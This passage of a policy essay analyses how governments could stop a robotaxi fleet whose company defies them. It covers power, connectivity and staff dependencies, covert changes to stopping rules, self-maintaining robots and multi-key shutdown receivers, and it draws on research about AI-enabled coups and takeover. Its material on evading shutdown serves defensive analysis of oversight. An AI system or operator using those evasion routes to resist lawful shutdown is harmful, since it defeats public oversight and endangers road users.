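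| Mechanics | half the cars within a week, 95% within a month | state or national government | road safety, because faulty cars keep driving | mechanics from other cities |
| Specialised parts | about a third of the cars in the year after stocks run out | national or foreign government | other owners of the same model | stockpiles, parts from broken cars |

A fleet's stopping time depends on how long officials take to act as well as on its endurance. It is

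D + T

where D is the time officials need to decide and T is the shortest endurance among the dependencies that they cut off and the company cannot replace in time. Once a quick measure has worked, a slow one adds nothing. But the slow one is still useful as insurance. If the company got its cars back online with another carrier's SIM cards, for example, they would still need a charger by the end of the day.

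Several measures also work better together. Suppose police block the depots at four in the morning, when 800 of the 1,000 cars are inside. The other 200 would run out of charge within about 13 hours unless they reached public chargers. If carriers also blocked these cars' SIM cards, most would stop within minutes.

### The case for government control

A robotaxi fleet is hard to hide. The city has the plans of its depots, the utility has meters at them, and each car weighs two tonnes and has a number plate. About 42 police officers could guard all five depots around the clock. A company could hardly hold out against the government, because it has to protect everything its cars need, while the government only has to cut off one thing the company can't replace.

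Suppose the government tries five measures, one each against the mobile connection, the depots, their electricity, the remote agents and the engineers. If each has an even chance of working and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 97 per cent.

The company also needs people. A judge can jail managers who defy a court order, and staff may refuse to help before that happens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes human reluctance to follow illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. It also argues that anyone who tried to build a private army today would need many people for a long time, so the authorities would notice and shut it down.

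This case is strong, but the 97 per cent estimate is too high because the outcomes of the five measures are not independent. If there were a 30 per cent chance that a court or a divided government blocked all five at once, the chance of success would fall to 68 per cent.

Staff may also be more loyal to the company than they appear. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which employees of robot companies come to trust their employers more than their governments. Those who disagree resign, leaving the employees most willing to defy the state. The scenario is fictional and assumes far more capable robots, but resignations could have the same effect at a robotaxi company during a long dispute. A shorter dispute would leave less time for such resignations.

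### Harm within one battery charge

A fleet can still do harm in the hours before its charge runs out. The average car has enough charge to drive about 94 miles, which would take it to any part of most cities. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, that hijacked autonomous cars could cause collisions or block roads that emergency services need. They are concerned about hackers and hostile states, but an operating company could give its own fleet the same orders without having to hack it.

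For cars already on the road, only cutting the mobile connection or switching off the servers might work fast enough, and neither would stop cars that already had their instructions and software that let them continue offline. A stronger reason for reassurance is that robotaxis can block streets and injure people but can't occupy a building or arrest anyone. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so 1,000 armed humanoid robots would be far more worrying than 1,000 robotaxis.

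Control over charging can end a long campaign by a fleet, but it cannot stop a plan that takes 20 minutes, so limits on what robots can do have to be in place before a confrontation. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning weapons on civilian robots, barring robots from zones around vulnerable sites, and designing robots without any ability they do not need for their jobs.

### The days before anyone acts

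Officials have usually taken much longer to decide than a robotaxi's battery lasts. The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving six days after three cars entered a construction zone, and nearly six months after similar incidents in May. Waymo stopped driving on freeways less than a day after the order. According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), a Waymo spokesperson said the pause began in all markets on 11 November, the day of the order. If so, Waymo stopped before the order became public, so publicity was probably not the reason.

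If officials took six days to decide (D) and the fleet ran for another 13 hours after its power was cut (T), it would stop after about 157 hours, and the officials' decision would account for more than nine-tenths of the delay. Deciding within a day would save five days, while replacing the power cut with a measure that works instantly would save 13 hours.

One reply is that open defiance is easier to judge than a safety problem. Officials needed time to work out whether Waymo's cars were dangerous, but they would know within minutes that a fleet was driving without a permit. They could also prepare, for example by agreeing with the utility and the carriers on who may give an order and how staff will check that it is genuine.

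However, a company can resist without openly breaking the law. Uber argued that the permit rule did not cover its cars. Waymo ignored Santa Monica's order to close its lots at night and argued that the city had misunderstood what its permits allowed, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*.

Political disagreement could add to the delay. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, support for the robot companies becomes a party issue, and most legislatures fail to agree on any law to regulate them. Preparation lets officials carry out a decision faster, but they may still fail to agree on one.

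### Staff and servers abroad

About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines, and a foreign company might keep its servers and engineers in its home country. The government where the fleet operates can't arrest staff or search data centres abroad.

If the company moves its servers and remote staff abroad, a national government can still cut them off from the cars. Signals from abroad usually reach a robotaxi through a local mobile carrier, which the government can order to block the fleet. The depots and chargers are also local. Moving servers and staff abroad therefore protects them from seizure much better than it protects the fleet from a shutdown. Satellite links could bypass the carrier, but the company would first have to fit an antenna to every car.

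A company's home government can also put pressure on its managers personally, because they have homes and families there. According to the newsletter *Control Plane*, China's main economic planning agency summoned two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and officials told them they could not leave China during a review of the company. Manus does not run robots, but the same method would work on the head of a robotaxi company. When a fleet operates abroad, the host government can use this method only on managers who are in the country.

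### Blocked roads and lost rides

If 800 cars lost their connection while driving, about eight times as many could stop in the road as did in Wuhan. Ambulances would have to get past them. A government might reasonably decide that stopping the fleet was more dangerous than letting it run for another day.

The best response is to stop the fleet in stages. Police could block the depots at night to keep most of the cars off the road. Carriers could then disconnect the remaining cars one district at a time, with towing crews already waiting. Ten crews that needed an hour per car would clear 200 cars in 20 hours. Stopping the fleet this way is slower than disconnecting every car at once, and the company would be warned once the first district was disconnected. It makes sense if the cars are driving normally without a permit, but not if they are already hurting people.

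The city would also lose some 18,000 rides a day, at Waymo's rate of about 18 rides per car per day. Buses, taxis and private cars could absorb most of these in 2026. That would change if people gave up their own cars and one company dominated transport, a danger that *Regulating Robotaxis* (Smith and Wansley, 2026) discusses at length. A shutdown might then keep nurses from reaching a hospital. Officials would hesitate to order one, and the company could count on this when deciding whether to obey.

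Smith and Wansley want regulators to open the market to competitors and ban contracts that lock customers in. If three companies each had a third of the cars, a city could stop one and keep two-thirds of the service. They also propose requiring robotaxi companies to keep enough vehicles for emergencies. That rule would protect passengers, but it would help little in a dispute with the company that owned those vehicles.

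Regulators could also act before a fleet becomes indispensable. After the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Phil Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. They were thinking of large failures such as the blackout, but a regulator could also check at that point whether the city could manage without the fleet.

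### A company that prepares

A company that expected a confrontation could store electricity and spare parts, train office staff to plug in cars, and rewrite the rules that make its cars stop.

Officials would probably notice generators and large batteries. They might miss a stock of spare parts, but the stock would protect the company only against a cutoff of parts, which is one of the slowest measures in the table.

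A software update that let the cars drive longer without a connection would do far more to help the company resist. It would need no building work or deliveries, and nobody outside the company would see it. Cutting the connection now stops a fleet within minutes, but after the update it could take a day or more.

A regulator could check the stopping rules by disconnecting some cars without warning. This would show how the cars behave that day, but the company could update them the next morning. Vermeer and colleagues suggest allowing robots to receive updates only over a cable at authorised charging stations. Since robotaxis charge every day, this would delay a change by about a day. The restriction would help more if someone outside the company had to approve each update.

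The same paper proposes that governments require robots to have a wireless receiver that can put them into a safe shutdown. If the receiver worked separately from the driving software, officials could stop a car without the company's servers or engineers. Hackers could also attack the receiver, and the paper warns that a weakness shared by many robots could let an adversary control them together. A receiver that could stop a car but not steer it would limit that danger to traffic jams.

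Some safety measures would make resistance easier. Cummings wants the federal government to require backup for remote assistance in case of a catastrophe. Such backup would have helped during the blackout, but it would also help a company resist if the police closed its main assistance centre. A regulator that requires backups should consider who controls them.

In a more extreme scenario from Forethought, a company with many factories and general-purpose robots prepares to resist a government plan to break it up. Its chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones. This depends on AI far beyond current systems, and no robotaxi company could do anything like it in 2026. Any robotaxi company can, however, change its cars' stopping rules. Preparation is the hardest of the five objections to answer, because the government may discover that the rules have changed only when it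 tries to stop the cars.

### Stopping the fleet and using it

Even if the government stops the fleet and has 1,000 cars in its pounds and at the roadside, it can't send one of them across town, because the cars accept only commands signed with the company's private key.

To run the service, the government would need the key, the servers and the staff. At the ratios used above, the staff would be about 500 depot workers and 100 remote assistance agents across all shifts, plus engineers who know the dispatch system. Most depot workers would probably stay if they were paid. But a few engineers could stop the government from using the fleet by refusing to work, just as they could have stopped the company.

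The most promising route is for a court to appoint a receiver, who would manage the company on the court's behalf. The receiver could tell the staff to carry on working and pay them from the company's accounts. This could keep the cars, keys and servers working together, whereas a police raid would probably separate them. But it works only if the company is within the court's jurisdiction and the staff accept the receiver.

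Hackers or disloyal insiders might take control of a fleet remotely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a successful cyberattack on automated forces can let the attacker use them as well as stop their owner from using them. If this happened to a robotaxi fleet, the company and the government would be on the same side, so depot staff could keep the parked cars inside while mobile carriers blocked service to the rest. A government can therefore rely on the fleet's physical dependencies more against a hijacker than against the company, which knows about them and can prepare.

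Shutting down a fleet is usually enough to protect the public. Taking possession of a working fleet matters mainly when the public depends on it or the government wants to use the robots itself.

### Which government can do what

No single government controls everything in the combined table.

| Government | What it can reach | What it would struggle to reach alone |
|---|---|---|
| City | streets, depot gates, zoning, and in some cities the electricity | driving permits, mobile carriers, servers |
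| State | driving permits, depots, private utilities, assistance centres on its territory | staff in other states, national mobile networks |
| National government of the host country | mobile carriers, staff in every state, recalls, imports of parts | servers, engineers and agents abroad |
| Foreign government | servers, staff or factories on its own territory | depots, chargers and cars in the host country |

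Cities differ in how easily they could cut off a depot's power. Los Angeles owns its electricity utility, so its own staff could disconnect a depot, while San Francisco would need the help of PG&E, which answers to state and federal regulators. Bryant Walker Smith called local officials some of the best informed but least empowered people in the field.

A bill in the US Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would let local officials clear robotaxis from an area during an emergency without waiting for the company, according to ZURB's *The robotaxi got a fare box*. ZURB is a design firm, so it is not a strong source on legislation. Even with such a law, an official's order would still have to reach the cars. If it went through the company's servers, a company that resisted could ignore it, whatever the law required.

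Governments can also work against each other. The Trump administration is loosening federal rules to speed up the use of autonomous vehicles, Axios reports, yet the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of the vehicles about "a disturbing trend" of them getting in the way of police, ambulances and fire engines. If California banned a fleet that the federal government wanted to keep running, federal lawyers could ask a judge to set the ban aside. State police could hold the depot gates while the judge considered the case, and a few days would be long enough to stop the cars, though over several weeks the judge's decision would matter more.

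The company could also move its fleet elsewhere. Uber had warned that it might take its cars to places with friendlier rules, and a company can transport robotaxis by lorry. The first state would still have achieved its aim of removing the cars, but another government would have to deal with them.

### When the government sides with the company

A company's dependence on outside supplies and services restrains it only if someone who can cut them off wants to. If a national government wanted a robot company to ignore the courts or to help the government against its opponents, mobile carriers would keep the cars connected and police would guard the depots, so the company would not need to stockpile anything.

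Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage a coup with the help of AI. Today they would have to persuade human soldiers to take part. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the related argument that a government can't antagonise its police and army too much because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Robots that obeyed every order would remove this restraint. Both arguments concern automated security forces, and a fleet of unarmed taxis would replace very few soldiers.

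A government might also become too dependent on the company to oppose it. Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* that police and armies may come to depend entirely on the leading AI company, because only its systems can defend against equally capable ones. A police force that patrolled with a company's robots could hardly cut off that company's servers. Her argument assumes that one company gets far ahead of the others, which had not happened when she wrote.

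A dispute over Waymo's permit records shows a much milder form of alignment. When Waymo sued to keep the records private, the California DMV stayed neutral and left a member of the public to oppose the company. The American Prospect called this a sign of "government capture". The DMV has since barred Waymo from freeways, so its neutrality in one lawsuit is weak evidence that the company controlled it.

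If a company and its national government acted together, others could still interfere. A state government could close the depots, though the national government might send forces to reopen them. The Philippines could close its assistance centres, and workers could stay at home. Regulators who force a company to keep its servers, keys and agents inside the country make it easier for the national government to stop the fleet, but they also remove one way for foreign governments to stop it if the company and national government act together.

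Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that armies should buy these systems from several companies. Orders could require approval from several senior officials, and perhaps judges could veto them. Cotra wants companies to train their AI to obey the law rather than the company, and a third party to check that they do. For a robot fleet, this could mean that more than one independent body has the power to order a shutdown, but several must agree before anyone can take command of the robots. Even the power to stop robots needs limits, because a government could use it to strand its opponents' voters on election day.

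## How self-maintaining robots would weaken these dependencies

A government that wants to stop a fleet may get help from the fleet's workers. Depot staff can stay at home, and remote assistance agents can refuse to answer the robots' requests. Companies are automating these jobs to save money, which also removes people who might have obeyed a court instead of their employer. Full self-maintenance would remove most of them, but in 2026 robots could do only the simplest parts of these jobs outside a laboratory.

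### Charging without staff

In May 2026 the Dutch-American company Rocsys presented the M1, a robotic arm that hangs from a rail above a row of parking bays and charges robotaxis. The arm uses computer vision and can serve up to ten bays, according to IAA Mobility's *Rocsys Presents Automatic Multi-Charging System for Robotaxi Fleets* (2026). The M1 was still being piloted at the time. Rocsys plans a large-scale rollout from 2027 with an unnamed robotaxi company, and wants to supply thousands of bays in North America and Europe within five years. Its earlier chargers seem to be further along, since IAA Mobility shows them connected to driverless trucks in a container port.

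One arm could probably serve ten charging stalls. If each car charges for 45 minutes, the arm has to make ten connections and ten disconnections in that time, or one every two and a quarter minutes. A fleet of 1,000 cars needs about 67 fast-charging stalls in constant use, so seven arms could serve it, though it might need fifteen if many cars charge at the same time of day.

According to Axios' *Rocsys unveils robotic robotaxi charging system*, Rocsys claims its system could save up to $1.7 million a year in a depot with 50 bays. If a worker costs $30 an hour, that is about 27 full-time jobs. Rocsys also claims that labour efficiency could improve by up to 75 per cent, which might mean 75 per cent fewer hours or 75 per cent more work per hour. These figures come from the seller, and the system is still being piloted. But two likely buyers agree with the general move towards automation. Ming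 Maa of Moove AV called automated depots "table stakes", meaning a basic requirement, and Neha Palmer, who heads Terawatt Infrastructure, said opening a flap and plugging in a car is not very complicated.

If Rocsys keeps to its schedule, robots will take over plugging in vehicles before they can do much else in the depot. A government would then lose its quickest way to use depot labour against a company.

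Wireless charging would remove the need for an arm too. A coil in the ground creates an alternating magnetic field, which drives a current in a second coil under the car, so the car only has to park in the right place. When Tesla presented the Cybercab in October 2024, it said the car would charge this way. But Tesla's plans for the Irving depot list 16 fast chargers, so the company may not expect to rely on wireless charging soon.

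The main drawback of wireless charging is that it is slow. The American engineering standard for it covers up to 11 kilowatts. At that rate, replacing the 97 kilowatt-hours that a larger robotaxi uses in a day would take almost nine hours, and 1,000 such cars would need about 370 pads in constant use. Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee charged a passenger car wirelessly at 100 kilowatts in 2024, but they used experimental equipment.

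### Robots that change their own batteries

In July 2025 the Shenzhen company UBTECH announced that its humanoid robot Walker S2 could replace its own battery in three minutes without switching off, according to EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025). UBTECH says the robot carries two batteries and can run on one while it uses both arms to replace the other with a charged one. If a charge lasted two hours, the robot would spend about 2 per cent of its time swapping batteries.

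People still have to install the battery-swapping station, connect it to the mains and stock it with batteries that fit. Once they have, the robot could work around the clock without anyone plugging it in.

UBTECH began mass production and delivery of its Walker S2 humanoid robot in November 2025, with orders worth more than 800 million yuan, according to the company announcement carried in AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*. But the robot is much better at looking after its battery than at its actual work. UBTECH said in January 2026 that Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. The aircraft maker Airbus, one of the buyers, calls its use of the robots an "early concept testing phase". UBTECH made 500 Walkers in 2025 and wants to make 10,000 a year, and for the robots to reach 80 per cent of human productivity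 by 2027.

A robot that works at half human speed can still do as much in 24 hours as one and a half people on eight-hour shifts, as long as it doesn't break down.

The Chinese carmaker Nio already has thousands of battery-swapping stations, where a machine unbolts a customer's battery from below the car and fits a charged one within about five minutes. A robotaxi company with such stations would not need people to plug in its cars, and the spare batteries would also give it a reserve of energy. One full 80-kilowatt-hour spare for each car could keep the fleet working for about 20 hours after the power failed, though buying a thousand spares for a fleet of a thousand cars would be very expensive.

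### Cleaning and inspection

Rocsys mounts its charging arm overhead partly so that workers have room to clean and inspect cars while they charge. It hopes to automate those jobs too, but has not yet done so. In 2024 Tesla showed a video of a robotic arm vacuuming a Cybercab and wiping its screen. The video was short and the cabin had been prepared, so it is weak evidence that such an arm could clean up vomit or find a phone under a seat.

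Inspection is easier to automate than repair because it doesn't involve removing or replacing parts. Car dealerships can already buy drive-through scanners that photograph a vehicle's tyres and underside, and robotaxis monitor themselves for many faults. A scanner can find a damaged tyre but can't change it, so for now scanners mostly help workers find what needs repair.

Cars that no longer carried passengers would mainly need their sensors cleaned, and Waymo already fits small wipers to some of its sensors. Cutting off cleaning would therefore be a much less effective way for a government to stop a fleet than one might expect from the number of cleaners in a depot.

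### AI in place of remote assistance agents

Software can reduce the need for remote assistance agents by prioritizing requests, shortening the time each answer takes, or answering requests itself. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that prioritizes requests and might help agents answer them faster.

1. The car sends a short message to a data centre. It contains nearby lane markings, the positions and likely movements of other road users, and the path the car plans to take.
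2. A language model, which can process these coordinates as well as text, describes the scene and judges the plan.
3. The model gives the car an urgency score from 0 to 10. A plan that is safe and efficient gets 0, one that is safe but inefficient gets 5, and one that is immediately dangerous gets 10.
4. An agent sees the most urgent cars first, with an explanation, and decides what to do.

The researchers trained the model on 12,754 examples and tested it on 1,982 more. They took the scenes from recordings of human driving and made bad plans by replacing the driver's path with a different manoeuvre, such as speeding up instead of keeping a steady speed. Another AI model drafted the scores and explanations, and people checked them.

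The system failed in about 12 per cent of the tests, meaning that its score was lower than the checked score or more than two points higher. The best general-purpose model did only slightly worse, failing in just under 14 per cent. The test used recorded scenes, so it doesn't show whether the system would help agents free stuck cars sooner. In a blackout like San Francisco's, good ranking could let agents deal first with a car that was blocking a fire engine, but it would not reduce the number of cars needing help.

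AI that answers requests would make a much bigger difference to staffing. Suppose 3,000 cars each make three requests an hour and each answer takes two minutes. Answering them all would keep 300 agents busy. Waymo had about 70 on duty in February 2026. If AI answered nine out of ten requests, 30 agents would be enough on average. But AI would presumably handle the easy ones, and if the rest took ten minutes each, they would keep 150 agents busy.

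Waymo says the software in its cars already resolves most requests for help before an agent answers. Answering the rest automatically is riskier, because those are the situations in which the car's software was unsure.

Where AI replaces remote agents, the fleet may depend on a data centre instead. Peng and colleagues ran their model in one, so a government could still cut it off from the cars. But the link would be harder to block, because each message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for a full set of camera images. Over a slow connection of one megabit per second, such as a weak satellite link, the message would take a third of a second and the images more than three minutes. The model needs only about 18 gigabytes of memory, so a future robotaxi might carry a similar one on board and need no connection for this task.

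### Robots that replace their own parts

In a laboratory at Columbia University, a simple robot steered by a person has replaced one of its own parts. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots from identical motorised bars (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025). Each bar is 28 centimetres long, can stretch to 43 and has magnets at both ends that grip other bars. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

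In the main growth experiment, six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined. The combined shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. It then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope.

The repair experiment began with a tetrahedron whose walking stick had to act as a dead part.

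1. The robot attached itself to a spare bar that lay on the slope.
2. The dead bar pulled in its magnets, fell off and rolled away.
3. The robot toppled over twice to get into position.
4. It lifted the spare bar, swung it into place and walked on. The whole repair took about six minutes.

All of this needed a lot of human preparation. The researchers built a sloping, carpeted course with a ledge and an obstacle in the right places, and left the spare bar where the robot could reach it. A person at a keyboard controlled the bars in every physical experiment. Folding the flat shape into a tetrahedron took 37 attempts, while the team adjusted the course and the person learned the controls. It worked on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In another experiment, one robot helped lift other bars into a tetrahedron. The team developed the method over 61 trials, and the final version succeeded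 three times out of ten.

The study is good evidence that a machine made of interchangeable parts can exchange one of them, but it provides little evidence about how a robot would find a fault or choose a repair, because people did both. A robotaxi also has thousands of different parts, many of them bolted in place behind panels. Robots could repair it more easily if its sensors and computers were as easy to remove as Walker S2's battery, and a company that designs its own vehicles could build them that way.

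### When robots fix most faults

The earlier repair model assumed that each car needs a mechanic every τ days on average. Suppose robots can fix a share c of those faults. People then have to fix only the remaining share, 1 − c, so the average time until a car needs a person rises to

τ<sub>h</sub> = τ / (1 − c)

If nobody comes, the share of cars still working after t days is

S(t) = exp(−(1 − c)t/τ)

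With τ at ten days and c at 0.9, a car needs a person every 100 days instead of every ten.

| Share of faults robots can fix (c) | Average time until a car needs a person | Working after 7 days | Working after 30 days | Half the fleet has stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | 50% | 5% | 7 days |
| 0.5 | 20 days | 70% | 22% | 14 days |
| 0.9 | 100 days | 93% | 74% | 69 days |
| 0.99 | 1,000 days | 99% | 97% | nearly 2 years |

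If faults that need a person occur every 10 days on average, robots that can fix 90 per cent of faults raise the average to 100 days, and robots that can fix 99 per cent raise it to 1,000. For example, suppose that out of every 100 faults, 60 are worn or damaged tyres, 30 are faulty sensors and the other 10 are all different, such as a chewed cable or a door bent by a lorry. Robots that can change tyres raise the average from 10 to 25 days, and robots that can also replace sensors raise it to 100. After that, the average depends only on the rare faults. Halving their number would double it, but tyres that last twice as long would add nothing, because robots already change them.

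Repairs for rare faults are also the hardest to automate, because robots have few examples of each fault to learn from and each may need its own tool. In a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee similarly argues that, across the whole economy, even if a robot does 99 per cent of a job, somebody still has to be on site for the last 1 per cent.

The table also leaves out breakdowns of the repair robots. A fleet of 1,000 cars might have 100 faults a day, 90 of which robots can fix. If the company has ten repair robots that can each fix 15 cars a day, that is more than enough. But if each repair robot breaks down every ten days on average, and the others can fix only half of its faults, it will last 20 days on average without human help.

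After about 13 days, too few repair robots would be left to keep up with repairs. After 30 days, about 540 cars would still be working, compared with 740 if the repair robots had never failed. After 60 days, about 140 would be working instead of 550. The company could slow this decline by keeping spare repair robots in storage or by making them from the same parts as the cars, as the Columbia team did with its bars. Either way, the robots' ability to repair each other matters as much as their ability to repair cars.

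### How much of itself a robot system can make

Robots that repair a fleet use up spare parts, which some other system has to make. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC planned to open near Lake Yamanaka, where industrial robots would make other industrial robots. FANUC expected 100 supervisory staff to be enough for about $70 million of output in the first year. Even with that much automation, the plant would still have depended on those supervisors and on materials and parts from elsewhere.

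Closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that a system can produce. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, applied the idea to a factory on the Moon. The factory would start as a 100-ton "seed" and build copies of itself from lunar soil. Freitas and Zachary divide closure into matter, energy and information, which means the factory has to shape its own materials, power itself and control the work. It also has to make every kind of part it needs, in sufficient numbers and quickly enough.

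The NASA team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to obtain each chemical element:

R<sub>n</sub> = O<sub>n</sub> / (E<sub>n</sub>I<sub>n</sub>)

R<sub>n</sub> is the kilograms of soil needed for one kilogram of product. O<sub>n</sub> is the element's share of the product, I<sub>n</sub> is its share of the soil, and E<sub>n</sub> is the fraction of it that the factory extracts, which the team set at 0.93.

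Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a machine that is half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply its iron. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that is 1 per cent copper would need almost 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply its copper.

This is why the last part of closure requires so much more soil. The team found that 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would supply more than 90 per cent of the materials. Complete closure took 45 kilograms for the team's own factory design, which used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mixture of 84 elements like the one American industry used. The report therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth, as "vitamins". Freitas and Zachary mention microelectronics, ball bearings and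 precision instruments as possible vitamins. The later paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a stricter standard, requiring nearly 100 per cent closure for true self-replication, including all the tools that make the parts.

The vitamins limit how long the system can do without outsiders, as rare faults do in the repair model. A system that makes a high percentage of its parts by weight can still depend on outside suppliers, because a robotaxi can't drive without its computer, however little the computer weighs. But light parts are easy to store. At the failure rates assumed earlier, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need about 50 replacement computers a year, while growing to 10,000 cars would take 9,000 new ones. A government that cut off the supply of chips could therefore stop a fleet from growing long before it reduced the number of cars already on the road.

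### How fast robots could build more robots

Some researchers expect automation to go much further than this. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI able to do all the cognitive work people do could also control robots, so machines would take over physical production and build their own replacements.

Binder bases his estimate on US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced, its physical output could double about once a year, or in less than two years once he allows for construction time. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. The estimate depends on AI that doesn't exist yet, and Binder writes that current systems are not close to it.

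Binder also considers a case where people still have to do one task in 20. Output could then grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. The arithmetic is the same as in the repair model, where 1/(1 − 0.95) is 20. But he assumes that the freed workers are willing to help. A company that a government is trying to stop can't count on that, and production would stop if nobody did the remaining task.

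In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not reach that point within 10 years. Lee gives this less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Part of their dispute is about how durable robots are. Lee points out that a humanoid isn't economical if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their control software than by their bodies. They also disagree about chip factories. Lee believes much of the knowledge needed to run them exists only in the heads of experienced staff. If those staff all disappeared, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the machines. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this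 knowledge, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

These estimates are personal judgements about a whole economy, which would be far harder to run without people than a taxi fleet. A robotaxi company could stop needing mechanics decades before mines and chip factories stopped needing workers.

### Why chips, batteries, land and energy last longer

A company can replace a worker who plugs in cars with a single robot arm, but to replace an outside chip supplier it would need a chip factory, the machines inside it, and suppliers of pure chemicals and silicon. MERICS reports that Texas Instruments, whose components UBTECH uses in its robots, has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots for its semiconductor plants. Robots might one day do more of the work of making their own chips, but so far UBTECH's deals with large technology companies are only pilots.

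Batteries are similar, since most of the world's lithium-ion cells come from Chinese factories. Robots that could swap their own batteries would still depend on factories to make new ones. A robotaxi that drives 190 miles a day covers almost 70,000 miles a year, so a battery that lasts 250,000 miles would need replacing after about three and a half years. If a government cut off the supply of cells, the company would eventually run out of working batteries, but this would take a long time.

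Replacing depot workers with robots would hardly change how much energy a fleet needs. A thousand of the larger robotaxis would still use 97 megawatt-hours a day. To generate that from sunlight, the company would need about 10 hectares of solar panels (some 14 football pitches), even in sunny weather, plus batteries for the night. The site would be easy to see from the air, and the company couldn't move it quickly.

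Binder expects electricity supply to grow relatively slowly even in a fully automated economy, because power stations and networks need so much capital. In his model, supply first doubles in about four years and doubles again in two more, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of machines within a few years. He thinks land and minerals would not stop that growth. But every new factory and charger would still be on some government's territory.

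### What changes for governments

At the staffing ratios used earlier, a fleet of 1,000 cars needs about 500 depot workers and 100 remote assistance agents. If robots and AI did nine-tenths of that work, 60 people would remain, and the company would have far fewer people to persuade to keep working. It could choose them for their loyalty and pay each ten times as much without raising its total wage bill. A strike by those 60 would still stop some of the work, and the few who could fix rare faults would have more influence than any mechanic has today.

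Workers can also tell the authorities what a company is doing. Depot staff would notice a stockpile of batteries, and remote agents would notice if cars stopped sending requests for help. An automated depot has fewer people to notice such signs, so a government would take longer to find out that a company was preparing to resist.

The engineers who can command the whole fleet may stay important for longer. But Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. If AI also ran the dispatch system, the only people able to call the cars in might be the managers who had decided to ignore the government.

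Self-maintaining robots would weaken measures against depots and power supplies less than measures against workers. Police vans blocking a depot's gate would trap the cars whether or not anyone worked inside, and a power cut would stop both robotic and manual chargers. A ban on human mechanics would halve today's fleet in a week, but would take more than two months to do so if robots could fix 90 per cent of faults.

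Automation could let a company spread its charging across more sites. A company gathers its cars in a few depots partly because it has to staff each one. Wireless charging pads need no staff, so it could put ten in each of 37 ordinary car parks. Police would then have 37 sites to close instead of five. The electric utility could shut the sites down more easily than the police, because it would have to connect each one and would know where it was.

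Besides replacing soldiers, full automation would make governments less dependent on their citizens' taxes, which Binder warns would weaken political accountability. Workers can refuse to help either a defiant company or an abusive government, so laws that give officials control instead would restore only the protection against companies.

### Building in a way to stop

As physical dependencies weaken, governments could require a deliberately designed one, such as the shutdown receiver that Vermeer and colleagues proposed. Officials would send the receiver a signed message naming a fleet, an area and a time limit, and it would check the signature before making the car pull over.

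The signature on a stop command is essential because it lets the receiver check who sent the command. In August 2023, somebody in north-western Poland halted about 20 trains by broadcasting the emergency stop signal, which was three tones on a known radio frequency. The trains had no way to check who had sent it.

Requiring a signature moves the risk to whoever holds the key. Dividing control among several bodies, such as a court, a safety regulator and the police, can reduce this risk. Suppose there are five holders, each with a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or refusing when an order is justified, and a 5 per cent chance of supporting a wrongful order because of hacking or political pressure. If their failures are independent, the chances of blocking a justified order and of approving a wrongful one depend on how many holders must agree.

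| Holders who must agree | Chance that a justified order goes out | Chance that a wrongful order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | over 99.99% | 23% |
| Three of five | 99% | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | less than 0.0001% |

Requiring three of the five keys works better than a single key on both counts. But these chances are invented, and the failures wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that controlled its courts could pressure several holders at once. A programming error in the receiver could also let a hacker in without any key.

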